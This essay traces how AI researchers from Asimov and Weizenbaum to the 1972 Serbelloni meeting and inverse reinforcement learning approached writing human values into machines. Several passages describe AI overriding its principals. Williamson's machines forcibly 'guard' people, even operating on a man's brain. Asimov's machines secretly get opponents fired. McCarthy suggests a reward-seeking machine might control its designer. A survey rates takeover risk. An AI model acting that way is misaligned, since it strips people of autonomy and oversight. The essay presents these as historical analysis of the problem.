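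A machine can apply a standard that nobody has written down for it. Most English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus", though few could state the rule, and a machine trained on enough English also gets the order right. But people may prefer a human even for something a machine can do well. A machine may be able to write an excellent letter of condolence, for example, and the widow may still want to hear from someone who knew her husband.

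### Asimov's laws and Williamson's directive

Isaac Asimov set out his three laws of robotics in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

In the story, two men on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that keeps out the heat, and one of them casually tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some. The area around the selenium pool is dangerous for robots, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its law about self-protection because it was expensive. The laws act on Speedy as competing forces. To use invented numbers, if the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 10 at every distance, and the danger pushes it back with a strength of 1,000 divided by the distance in metres, the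 forces balance at 100 metres. Speedy advances when it is 200 metres away, where the push is 5, and retreats when it is 50 metres away, where the push is 20. So it circles the pool at 100 metres and never brings the selenium. The men try to drive the robot home by adding to the danger, but it only settles into a new circle. Finally one of them puts himself in danger by walking out into the heat, and the law about human life overrides the other two.

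As worded, Asimov's laws put obedience above self-protection. If Speedy's makers had kept to this ranking, the robot would have walked on and perhaps broken down at the pool, leaving the men with neither robot nor selenium. The law about human life should have settled the matter from the start, because the men would die without the selenium. That law was worded well enough for this case, but nobody had told Speedy that the men's lives were at stake.

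In a later story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that manage the world economy depart from the wording of their rules. They conclude that protecting humanity matters more than protecting any one human being, and they quietly arrange for some of their opponents to lose their jobs.

In Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), the machines' directive is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" (quoted by lukeprog). It doesn't rank these three duties, which conflict whenever someone asks for something risky. In the story, the machines put guarding first. The directive also sets no minimum level of risk, so they stop people from driving, cooking with sharp knives and playing rough games. They count unhappiness as harm too. When a man can't bear this life, they operate on his brain, and because he is content afterwards, they have guarded him successfully by their standard. The inventor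 can't correct the directive, because he protected the machines against tampering so that nobody could use them for war.

Stories are weak evidence about machines because the author decides what happens, but these two show that a rule most readers would accept at first sight can permit, or even require, things they would hate. This is a reason to doubt that human values can be written in one to three sentences. It doesn't settle whether a much longer list of rules would work, or how long the list would have to be.

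### The frame problem

A different problem with long lists came up in logic. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a "reasoning program", a successor to the Advice Taker, that would act once it had proved that a plan would achieve its goal. They found that such a proof fails unless the program is also told what each action leaves unchanged.

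Their example was telephoning someone. In a simplified version, Ann wants to talk to Bob. She has a phone book, and her plan is to look up his number and then dial it. The program starts from these sentences, in which s₀ is the situation at the start and result(action, s) is the situation after she performs an action in situation s:

1. has(Ann, phone, s₀)
2. at(Bob, home, s₀)
3. knows(Ann, number, result(lookup, s))
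4. has(Ann, phone, s) and at(Bob, home, s) and knows(Ann, number, s) → talking(Ann, Bob, result(dial, s))

Call the situation after she has looked up the number s₁. By sentence 3, Ann knows the number in s₁. To apply sentence 4 there, the program also needs to prove that in s₁ she has a telephone and Bob is at home. But sentences 1 and 2 are only about s₀. As far as the program can tell, opening a phone book might make telephones vanish. Someone has to add two more sentences:

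5. has(Ann, phone, s) → has(Ann, phone, result(lookup, s))
6. at(Bob, home, s) → at(Bob, home, result(lookup, s))

The proof works once these sentences are added, but the number required can be very large, a difficulty known as the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes wrote that with n actions and m facts that can change, a programmer might need mn such sentences. Fifty actions and two hundred facts could require ten thousand, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged.

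McCarthy and Hayes suggested listing only what an action changes and presuming that everything else stays the same, as in a programming language, where giving one variable a new value leaves the others unchanged. They also considered an operator meaning "normally", because a call may fail even if Ann dials correctly. The phone book may have the wrong number, the telephone system may be out of order, or Bob may suddenly fall ill. They listed seven such possibilities and remarked that one can think of "as many additional difficulties as we wish". With this operator, the program could conclude that the call would probably work, as long as it held no sentence to the contrary. They warned that these ideas were very tentative and might prove useless.

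The frame problem is about predicting what an action does, not whether anyone will mind. Suppose there is a vase next to the phone book, and Ann's quickest route to the book knocks the vase over. A program that had completely solved the frame problem would predict that the vase breaks and the telephone survives. It would still choose that route if its only goal was the conversation with Bob. AI safety researchers connected the frame problem with unwanted side effects only decades later.

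Specifying values raises a similar problem. A programmer who wants a machine to protect the vase, the carpet and the neighbours' sleep would have to list an enormous number of things that should stay the same, and would like a similar shortcut. But although unmentioned things usually do stay the same, it is much less safe to presume that people want them to. Someone who asks for dinner, for example, wants the onions chopped and cooked even if they never mention them. Leaving unmentioned things alone is still probably better than having no rule when a machine is unsure. The "normally" operator has a similar limit when the rules are about conduct. A program told that people should normally return what they borrow would return a knife to an owner who had just threatened to kill someone, unless somebody had listed that exception.

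McCarthy and Hayes did not discuss whether human values can be written as rules, but one of their examples bears on the question. They listed "What does he want?" directly after "What is 3 + 3?" among the questions an intelligent program should be able to answer. So they expected a program to treat people's wishes as facts it could find out, and nobody would need to write down every wish in advance. They did not explain how the program would find out.

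In the other remark, they mentioned that someone might get an intelligent program without understanding intelligence, by simulating natural selection among programs. They wrote that this "would seem to be a dangerous procedure", because people might lose control of a program if even its designer did not know how its intelligence worked. They made the point briefly, as one reason among others for preferring programs that people understand. But it is a reason from within symbolic AI for writing things down, and it applies to values as much as to facts.

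McCarthy and Hayes also thought ordinary language could express the facts people tell one another, but not what people know about how to recognise a particular face.

### Dreyfus and Papert

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, argued that much of human intelligence, like recognising a face, involves processing information in ways that step-by-step programs cannot. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, he compared AI researchers to alchemists who mistook some early successes for progress towards making gold. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks weak before counting out any moves. People also tell what is essential in a problem from what is incidental, and they tolerate ambiguity, resolving it as far as they need to. One of his examples was the order "stay near me", which means something different to a child in a crowd than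 to a fellow astronaut on the moon.

An order to a machine expresses what someone wants, so Dreyfus's argument bears on values even though he was not writing about them. "Near" does not mean a fixed distance. A programmer could add one rule for crowds and another for the moon, but the machine would then need a rule for telling which kind of situation it was in, and perhaps a rule for applying that one. Dreyfus, drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, concluded that people must at some point know what to do without a rule.

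Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, answered Dreyfus in a long draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). He distinguished three assertions in Dreyfus's work: that there is a limit to what machines can do, that AI had stagnated after its early successes, and that the limit was not far beyond what programs had already done. Papert wrote that he objected to Dreyfus's reasoning and had no interest in whether the conclusions were true. His maiden Aunt Agatha, he added, believed them just as firmly, on the honest ground that machines do not love or make jokes.

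Papert's main complaint was that Dreyfus inferred that no method existed whenever one failed or he couldn't imagine another. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every entry in turn, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from how slow that would be. Papert also thought Dreyfus ignored size, although a computer a million times larger might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed. In Papert's view, Dreyfus compared an exaggerated picture of people with a crude picture of programs. Papert called the exaggeration the "superhuman human fallacy", because people who describe their own behaviour as infinitely variable are describing something cleverer than a human being. He also pointed out that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of Dreyfus's papers was in press.

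In the memo, Papert replied to the argument from experience that we can't tell what produces thinking from the fact that it doesn't feel like following rules. He wrote that the sky looks like an unbroken blue, and seeing it doesn't reveal that the retina is a mosaic of separate cells.

Machines have since passed the limits Dreyfus saw in chess and translation, so Papert was right that Dreyfus had not shown what machines cannot do. But the best translation systems learned from enormous numbers of examples, and nobody could have written down what they learned about Russian. Dreyfus's observation about people has therefore held up better than his prediction about computers. This supports the claim that people cannot write down their values in full, at least if knowing what counts as cruel or tactless is like recognizing a face, but it gives little support to the claim that machines cannot apply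 those values.

### How ELIZA answered

Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA (1966) showed how much a few written rules could appear to do. A user typed a sentence, and ELIZA searched it for keywords. The most famous set of keywords and rules, called DOCTOR, made it answer like a psychotherapist. In the sample conversation that The Guardian (2023) reprints, a user writes that a boyfriend "says I'm depressed much of the time", and the program answers that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. It gets there in three steps:

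1. It swaps the persons, so that "I'm depressed much of the time" becomes "you are depressed much of the time".
2. It compares this with a pattern: the words "you are", followed at any distance by one of the words "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick".
3. It prints "I am sorry to hear you are" and adds the word it found.

Many of ELIZA's replies depend on swapping pronouns. When a user writes "my boyfriend made me come here", the program replies "your boyfriend made you come here". When it finds no keyword, it can return to something the user wrote earlier or print a stock phrase asking her to continue. Weizenbaum had the program play a therapist because a therapist can know nothing about the world without seeming odd. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes the question has a purpose.

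A user who wrote "The doctor denies that I'm depressed" would get the same condolences, because the rule doesn't depend on the words before "I'm". The program has no representation of sorrow or of depression being bad, and a programmer could make it express delight instead by changing "sorry" to "delighted".

People's reactions to ELIZA disturbed Weizenbaum. A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *Joseph Weizenbaum*, lists three: people wanted to talk to the program in private, therapists suggested automated therapy, and some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding natural language. His own secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford, who had written a similar program, proposed in 1966 that a computer might one day treat several hundred patients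 an hour.

These users may not all have been fooled. Joshua Lederberg, in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, asked whether many of them got something out of the dialogue while knowing that they were talking to themselves. One shallow program also doesn't show that no program can understand people. ELIZA is better evidence about its users. If people readily find sympathy in three lines of rules, they can learn very little from a machine's kind words about what standards it applies. People still respond this way to much better programs. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* describes a post by OpenAI's head of safety about an emotional, personal conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode.

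### Deciding and choosing

Weizenbaum did not at first draw a sharp line between people and machines. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) wrote that even people never understand one another absolutely. By 1972 he was writing about computing's effects on society. According to Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, a small meeting of AI researchers that year read Weizenbaum's article "On the Impact of the Computer on Society", which criticised the typical essay on computers for relying on the computer scientist to protect everyone else. Weizenbaum wanted people to look at the side effects of computing, including its effect on "man's image of himself".

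His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding means calculating what to do from given aims and facts. A program can do this, and by this standard it is all the General Problem Solver does. Choosing takes judgement, which can weigh things that have no common scale, and a person who has chosen can end a series of "why?" questions by answering "because I chose to". In Simon's terms, deciding means reasoning from value premises and factual premises to a conclusion, while choosing includes adopting the value premises.

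The distinction works better as a point about responsibility than as a description of mechanisms. A trained network can rank a kind but clumsy letter above a polished but cold one, although nobody has given it a scale for comparing kindness with polish. It is arguably still calculating, but perhaps a brain is too. Responsibility is a clearer difference. Someone who says "because I chose to" accepts the blame if the choice was bad. When a program recommends something, asking why leads back through its rules to programmers who may have left years ago, and a manager who only passed the recommendation on may not feel responsible for it.

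Weizenbaum used the distinction to argue that people should not give computers some tasks, including judging in court and psychiatry. He granted that a computer might reach correct decisions in some cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". This objection holds even if computers do the job well. Elsewhere in the book he took a weaker position, writing that since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". It is weaker because it would no longer apply if someone learned how to make computers wise.

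In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated from his book that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that a computer learns from its own experience of the world, which must differ from a person's, so its intelligence will always be "alien" in some human affairs. Lederberg, a geneticist, thought Weizenbaum based his prophecy that machines would never match human creative imagination mostly on personal faith, but he accepted something close to the argument about experience. He thought the knowledge behind compassion and judgement needs a lifetime of being human, of "having shared love", and he considered it unlikely and undesirable that anyone would give a machine that experience.

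The argument is plausible as an account of how people acquire such knowledge, but weaker as a limit on machines. People who have never had children can learn from others what it is like to lose one, well enough to know what not to say at a funeral, and a machine could learn from the same accounts. It might still go wrong in cases the accounts don't cover, much as Neisser feared machines would in unexpected circumstances. But if people also understand each other only partly, incomplete understanding alone cannot rule machines out.

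Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, compressed the book into a short argument:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to have computers deal with human affairs.

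The second premise claims that people cannot write everything down and that machines can use only what people have written down. Both were reasonable assumptions about the symbolic programs of the time, but machines that learn from examples weaken the claim about machines. The first premise is also open to question because, as Buchanan pointed out, it is sometimes desirable to treat people as anonymous. An election official, for example, should not consider each voter as a whole person before counting the vote, and many people would say the same kind of anonymity is desirable in a tax office.

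Buchanan and Lederberg had a stake in symbolic AI, since both had worked at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that helped chemists identify molecules. Buchanan's proposal for making programs less dangerous is still a good one. A program should be able to show its line of reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions, so that a competent manager can understand and overrule it. Symbolic programs suited this well because their reasoning consisted of readable steps. But a readable program is most likely to lack the values that people find hardest to put into words. A machine trained on examples may learn those values, but its user has no such list of steps to check.

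### McCarthy's objections

McCarthy attacked Weizenbaum's book in a 1976 review, "An Unreasonable Book", warning that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites abuse by people in authority. According to Weizenbaum, McCarthy thought the book's main points included that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people and that computers should not do some tasks. Weizenbaum denied ever having claimed any limit on computers' power to reason, but accepted the point about tasks.

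McCarthy observed that if a task should not be done at all, computers should not do it either. Weizenbaum agreed, but replied that psychotherapy is a good thing for people to do. He objected to machines doing it even if they "cured" the patients. Prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, he wrote, but it harms both the patient and the surgeon. He feared that treatment by a machine would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects.

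In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) preferred to say that lobotomy does not cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. If "cure" already excludes everything people would object to, then a machine that really cures its patients is fine by definition. This usefully shifts the problem to stating what a cure is. Similarly, when computer models gave bad advice, McCarthy wanted to blame the wrong assumptions people had put into them rather than logic, a view Wiener could have agreed with entirely.

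McCarthy argued that computers need not remain alien, citing people who are deaf, blind and unable to speak but still develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's. Their example shows that a mind can reach much the same understanding through much less sensory experience. But these people still have human bodies, get hungry and grow up in families, so their example is weaker evidence about a machine that does none of these things.

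McCarthy thought work on a computer therapist was premature until people understood mental processes better, and he did not defend any existing one. But he asked whether it would be immoral to try, given the precautions customary in medicine for testing whether a treatment works and what its side effects are. Lederberg also wanted the matter tested, and compared a therapy program to a book that a patient might benefit from reading. Testing seems the better approach for patients who would otherwise get no treatment. However, Weizenbaum's main worry was a gradual change in how people in general think about themselves. A trial would measure whether patients became less depressed but would be unlikely to detect such a change, and nobody had proposed a way to measure it.

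Weizenbaum had called some research obscene, and McCarthy asked for a definition so that "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of avoiding it. In effect, he wanted one of Weizenbaum's values written as a rule. Weizenbaum's book offered some guidance. It rejected substituting computers for functions that involve "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", and projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee. Buchanan objected that almost any interesting research has unforeseeable effects. Weizenbaum said that he was not asking others to adopt his criteria, only to refuse when an inner voice told them that something was wrong. He didn't think people needed experts to tell them what was moral. Buchanan answered that hearing that someone has consulted their conscience is little comfort, because nobody else knows what it says.

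## Why AI laboratories did not make machine values a research subject

In June 1972, four years before Weizenbaum's book, ten men met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. One of the risks they listed was that automated systems running a city might disregard human values. They agreed that the field needed more time to develop, and most of them showed little interest in continuing the discussion.

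AI researchers had taken part in such discussions before. Minsky and Simon both contributed to *Computers and the World of the Future*, a 1964 book on how computing would affect society. But the Serbelloni meeting produced enough letters and notes for Powell to work out what the researchers feared, what they proposed and why they put off acting.

### Who came and what they read

Donald Michie, who directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh, proposed the meeting, and the Rockefeller Foundation hosted it from 11 to 15 June. McCarthy and Cordell Green came from Stanford, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor from Xerox, Peter Will from IBM and Takayasu Ito from Mitsubishi Electric. Peter Landin and John Alan Robinson came from universities in London and Syracuse. Michie invited Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland and the only participant with no background in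 the field, as a "lay assessor".

Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also came. The villa's director, William Olson, counted her among the "non-conferees", and Green left her out of his outline of the discussions, so it is hard to tell what she contributed. Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

Powell found that McCarthy attended the meeting as an expert speaker, although Margaret Boden wrote in 2016 that he refused to join it. Boden's mistake is understandable, because McCarthy had told Michie in April that he doubted the meeting would be useful and thought they might waste each other's time. Powell mistakenly places McCarthy at MIT, which he had left about ten years earlier. *The First Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence Research at Stanford* (Earnest, 1973) lists him as principal investigator of Stanford's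 AI project.

Michie chose the reading mostly from work by friends and colleagues. It included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, McCarthy and Hayes's on the frame problem, and Green's on answering questions by proving theorems. The main dissent was Weizenbaum's 1972 article on computers and society. The list did not include Wiener's 1960 article, which dealt directly with machines that pursue the wrong purpose.

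Michie took the theme of the Serbelloni meeting from a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had helped found the Edinburgh department and then left for Bristol. Gregory, who did not attend the meeting, warned in the paper that important effects can have causes nobody notices. His example was horse-drawn buses, which had led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where the residents fell ill. He also argued that measuring outcomes could not settle whether to have a machine judge, because the question was a moral one. He thought the most important questions might concern "the ethics of responsibility".

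Michie first called the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". The title became "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research" during almost two years of correspondence with the foundation. A discussion of responsibility might conclude that researchers should stop doing something, whereas researchers can predict implications, good or bad, without changing their own work. Michie's plan of April 1971 listed only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers, but by the time of the meeting the terms of reference also covered benefits.

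### Human values and city networks

Green's outline lists the risks the group discussed. People might lose their freedom by handing decisions to machines, or lose control because they could no longer understand complex systems. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", or allow a democratic government to become tyrannical through better methods of detection and persuasion. Countries might enter "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The outline also includes the "disregard of human values by autonomous urban control networks".

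*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in Nature, explained how such networks might come about. Cities would use ordinary engineering to link the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals. Later the networks would probably become able to plan and make decisions, as a by-product of work on robots for space and the oceans. City dwellers could then depend on systems that nobody fully understood or controlled.

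In this article Michie kept the worry about understanding and control but left out the separate worry about human values. Suppose a traffic network's goal is to reduce the time vehicles wait at junctions. It might make pedestrians wait twenty minutes to cross, because the goal does not include their waiting time, just as McCarthy's airport goal did not include the cost of a taxi. This could happen even if the engineers understood the program perfectly and the mayor could switch it off at any time.

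The group's remedies dealt mainly with understanding and control. To stop megalomaniacs, the state could monitor large databases and restrict access to them. For the city networks, the group proposed audits of computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. An audit would help with the traffic network by showing how long pedestrians were waiting, but the auditor would already have to know that long waits were a fault. Neither Green's outline, as Powell describes it, nor Michie's article proposes research on how to get human values into a network.

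The participants signed a joint conclusion for the foundation. They wrote that computer science and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but that machine intelligence still had much further to develop. They did not commit to any further work.

### What 67 computer scientists expected

Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days of the meeting. He also used it to poll 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. The percentages for the question about timing come from Muehlhauser (2016), who took them from another 1973 paper. The other results come from Michie's article.

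| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will a computer show intelligence at adult human level? | Within 20 years: 27%. In 20 to 50 years: 32%. In more than 50 years: 42% |
| Will success cause human intellectual and cultural life to atrophy? | Most expected success to enhance it |
| How great is the risk that intelligent machines will eventually take over human affairs? | About half said "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming" |

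The questionnaire also asked when the research would bring significant industrial benefits. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) reports that the median estimate for human-level intelligence was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. That meant 2022, a much better guess than Good's 1978.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie wrote very little about his poll's method, and he did not say how many people answered the question about a takeover. Still, about half of those who did answer considered the risk more than negligible, so AI researchers neglected the subject even though some of them saw a danger. Michie did not ask what might cause a takeover or how to prevent one.

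### Michie's attempts to continue

After the meeting, Michie asked for £4,000 to fund a two-year study. He planned to consult the same group, along with expert witnesses on education and politics, subjects he admitted the group had treated superficially. Balfour warned him that the other members seemed to give the idea little support.

Michie then tried to hold a second conference, on the Greek island of Spetsai, in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he could not find enough money or participants. By then he was writing about the subject mainly to Balfour, the banker, and looking for what he called "broadening influences" outside AI. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and Shirley Williams, a minister in the Labour government. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977.

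Michie also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would include the social aspects of AI. The only preliminary reading he recommended was *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a survey of what researchers expected. Even Michie, the most persistent member of the Serbelloni group, thus treated these social aspects largely as a matter of forecasting. Forecasts can help researchers judge when a problem might become urgent, but not how to write a better goal for a machine.

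Others in the field also discussed the impact and dangers of AI. In 1970, Good called for an association to study the dangers, and the international AI conference of August 1973 held three sessions on funding, applications and impact. These discussions did not lead to technical work on machine values.

### Weak programs

The most obvious explanation is that the programs of the time were too weak for the question to seem urgent. Michie's article describes how limited they were. A robot project at Stanford could assemble a water pump from two main pieces, a gasket and six screws. Another robot planned how to push boxes between rooms without leaving a wedge in the same room as a box. Michie considered a trip to the tobacconist's shop much harder for a machine than flying to the moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked.

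Michie's simplest example was a blind robot hand in a world with only two places, "here" and "there". The hand had to bring a red object from one to the other, and it could only pick up, let go and move. Michie wrote that even in this world, the frame problem made automatic deduction unmanageable. Researchers who could not get a program to work through this task by deduction had little reason to start working on kindness or justice.

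Nobody ran experiments on machine values because programs were too weak, but that weakness does not fully explain the lack of theory. Wiener and Good had made their arguments without an advanced machine. McCarthy and Hayes wrote about a reasoning program that nobody could yet build, to find out what it would have to know. Someone could have asked in the same way what a program would need to know about people's wishes in order to pursue its goal without harming them.

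Michie came close to including this question when he listed seven abilities that a complete intelligent system should have, such as planning, recovering from errors and learning from past failures. One was the ability to accept new goals and find its own ways of achieving them, but the list did not include the ability to notice that a goal had left something out. Michie discussed the technical requirements in the main part of the article and the social dangers at the end, without connecting them. This separation probably mattered as much as the weakness of the programs, since researchers who regard a danger as a social consequence of their work are unlikely to look for a solution in program design.

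### Waiting for advice from AI

McCarthy had a more definite reason for waiting. Powell reports that McCarthy wrote, in the speech he planned for Serbelloni, that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". He thought people should ask the first intelligent system what would follow from different policies for using it. Green's outline includes a similar idea, that computers could help check new policy proposals.

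Accurate predictions would help. A system might have warned Gregory's housebuilders about the drains. But someone still has to decide which consequences are bad, and in Simon's terms that takes value premises as well as factual ones. The plan also requires the system to answer honestly about itself, so people would have to solve at least part of the problem before they could safely ask for its help. Good's plan to let a docile machine explain how to control it had the same weakness.

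McCarthy did not expect machines to want freedom or power, since someone would have to deliberately give them motives as complex as human ones. He thought it easier and better to have programs tell people how to achieve goals within stated constraints. But he saw a danger in systems that improved themselves in ways people did not understand. If a machine's task was to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him.

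Wiener's argument about domination had lacked this kind of mechanism. The machine needs only a reward that it can obtain in more than one way, not a will or a wish to rule. McCarthy did not turn the idea into a research problem, because he considered existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous and expected people to achieve artificial intelligence by understanding intelligence first. Researchers have since built the leading systems largely by training neural networks that they only partly understand.

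### Money and the Lighthill report

Michie was also defending his own department. Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted a general view of the field before it funded them, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, to write a survey. His survey is dated July 1972, the month after the Serbelloni meeting. The council published it the following year in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), which also contains a reply by Michie.

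Lighthill wanted to move money from building robots to industrial and biomedical uses, and he was especially critical of Michie's research. By one account that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government ended support for AI at all but two universities on the basis of Lighthill's report. Michie knew before Serbelloni that trouble was coming, and wrote in February 1972 that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it".

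Powell thinks this pressure may explain why Michie added benefits to a programme that originally covered only threats. The timing fits, and a researcher about to lose his funding has an obvious reason not to advertise the dangers of his work. But Michie, who had more to lose than anyone else at the meeting, was also the one who kept trying to continue it. If fear for his funding had been the main obstacle, he should have been among the first to drop the subject.

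The threat also came too late to explain the 1960s. Skinner describes how the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded AI generously from early in that decade and let researchers largely choose their own problems. They could have spent some of the money on machine values. Historians also disagree about whether funding was scarce throughout the 1970s. ARPA cut its support around 1973, but Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, dates the start of its "boomtimes" to about 1975. Lack of money may have made researchers more cautious in 1972, but they had already neglected machine values when funding was plentiful.

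### The rivalry with cybernetics

Wiener had raised his question from within cybernetics, so the field's decline might also explain why few people pursued the question. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (Rodemann and Bailie, 2025) quotes a bold version of this claim that Peter Cariani made in 2010. He wrote that by the mid-1960s the supporters of symbolic AI had gained control of national funding and "ruthlessly defunded cybernetics research". In his view, this ended work on self-organising systems, neural networks and adaptive machines.

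Other accounts give more ordinary reasons for the split between symbolic AI and cybernetics. Searson (2022), in *The computer got it wrong*, summarises two historians who attribute it mainly to differences in ideas and methods. Ronald Kline emphasises the disagreement over symbols and continuous signals, and Paul Edwards contrasts the attempt to create a mind in software with the attempt to build a brain in hardware. The Open University's *Conclusion* mentions competition for funding and possibly personal animosity. It also says that cyberneticists cared more about understanding than about building useful machines, and that the computers of the time may have been too weak for their systems.

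Cariani's dates are also too early for some of the work he mentions. Heinz von Foerster ran the Biological Computer Laboratory, a centre for research on self-organising systems at the University of Illinois, from 1958 until he retired in 1975. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, money for neural networks dwindled only after Minsky and Papert published a book in 1969 that proved limits on what simple networks could do. This partly supports Cariani, since two leaders of symbolic AI helped to damage a rival approach, though they did so with a mathematical argument that anyone could check.

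Symbolic AI clearly won the competition for standing. According to Communications of the ACM, McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon founded the three leading AI laboratories and were among the first ten people to receive the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. But AI researchers could win funding without taking it away from cyberneticists. Without evidence of a deliberate purge, such as records of AI researchers getting agencies to refuse cyberneticists' grants, "competition" is the safer word.

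Wiener probably had fewer readers because of the rivalry. McCarthy had chosen the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid dealing with him, and sixteen years later, when the Serbelloni group met to discuss machines that disregard human values, its reading list did not include Wiener's article. But it is less certain that better-funded cyberneticists would have solved his problem. Wiener left a warning and some suggestions, such as having an expert correct the machine's work, and someone else would have had to turn them into a research programme.

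### The charge that "too early" was disingenuous

Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous when they claimed it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research, and that they were really motivated by threats to their funding and their confident ideas about the future. She is right that they speculated freely. They filled in a questionnaire about the next fifty years, discussed whether people might merge with computers into "mixed societies", and drew up a list of risks that has held up well.

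However, the phrase "too early to speculate" is weak evidence of McCarthy's views. Powell takes it from the same page on which Boden wrongly says that McCarthy refused to attend. McCarthy himself thought that policy on human-level AI could wait until people knew more about it, which is consistent with speculating about its dangers.

McCarthy also gave this opinion privately to Michie two months before the meeting, along with his reasons and his doubts about holding the meeting at all, which suggests he believed it. Balfour, a banker with no AI laboratory to protect, was also unsure whether the time was right. The charge fits the joint conclusion better, because the participants sent that conclusion to a funder and it was vaguer than the risks they had just listed. Even for the joint conclusion, Powell writes that further research is needed to establish how concern about funding and faith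 in AI combined in each person.

McCarthy's case for waiting conflicts with his own forecasts. He told Michie that human-level AI might take five years or five hundred, because it could depend on a stroke of genius. He also expected a machine as intelligent as a person to become much more intelligent with just the next generation of computers. If both forecasts were right, people who waited until they knew how to build such a machine might have only a few years to decide what it should aim at.

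## How "value alignment" became a named research problem

The Serbelloni group decided in 1972 that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. AI researchers had no common name for the problem of what machines should aim at until 2014. Between those years, Good and Minsky each returned briefly to the problem, computer scientists worked out how a program could infer a goal from someone's behaviour, and a small institute outside the universities began to study what it called Friendly AI.

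### Good and Minsky in the 1980s

In 1959 Good called for machines that would aim to serve human beings. In a 1982 essay on ethical machines, he recognized how hard it would be to say what that meant, because philosophers had not come close to solving their problems in 2,500 years. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, Good asked whether people must solve these problems before designing "an adequate ethical machine". He thought they might instead build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the solutions.

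As with McCarthy's plan to ask the first intelligent system for policy advice, people would have to trust the machine before they knew how to make it trustworthy. They would also struggle to check its advice. Mathematicians can check a machine's proof line by line, but nobody has a comparable test for its answer to a moral question, such as whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient.

In 1984 Minsky, a leader of symbolic AI, wrote an afterword to *True Names*, a science fiction novella by Vernor Vinge. He warned that if we tell a program what we want and let it choose the means, we may find out too late that it has misunderstood us. The more methods it can choose from, the greater the risk. His examples included the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw, both of which Wiener had used in 1960. Minsky may have got them from Wiener, who had also worked at MIT, but both stories are well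 known.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published algorithms that let a program work out a goal nobody has written down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies numerical rewards and the program learns to collect as much reward as it can. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes someone's behaviour and looks for rewards that would explain it.

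Suppose a robot watches a woman walk to work. The road takes 10 minutes and the park takes 15, and she goes through the park. The robot can infer that walking in the park is worth at least 5 extra minutes to her. When a locked gate makes the park route 25 minutes long, she takes the road, so the park is worth at most 15 extra minutes. If the park route later takes 12 minutes, the robot can predict that she will choose the park, although it has never seen her choose between routes of these lengths.

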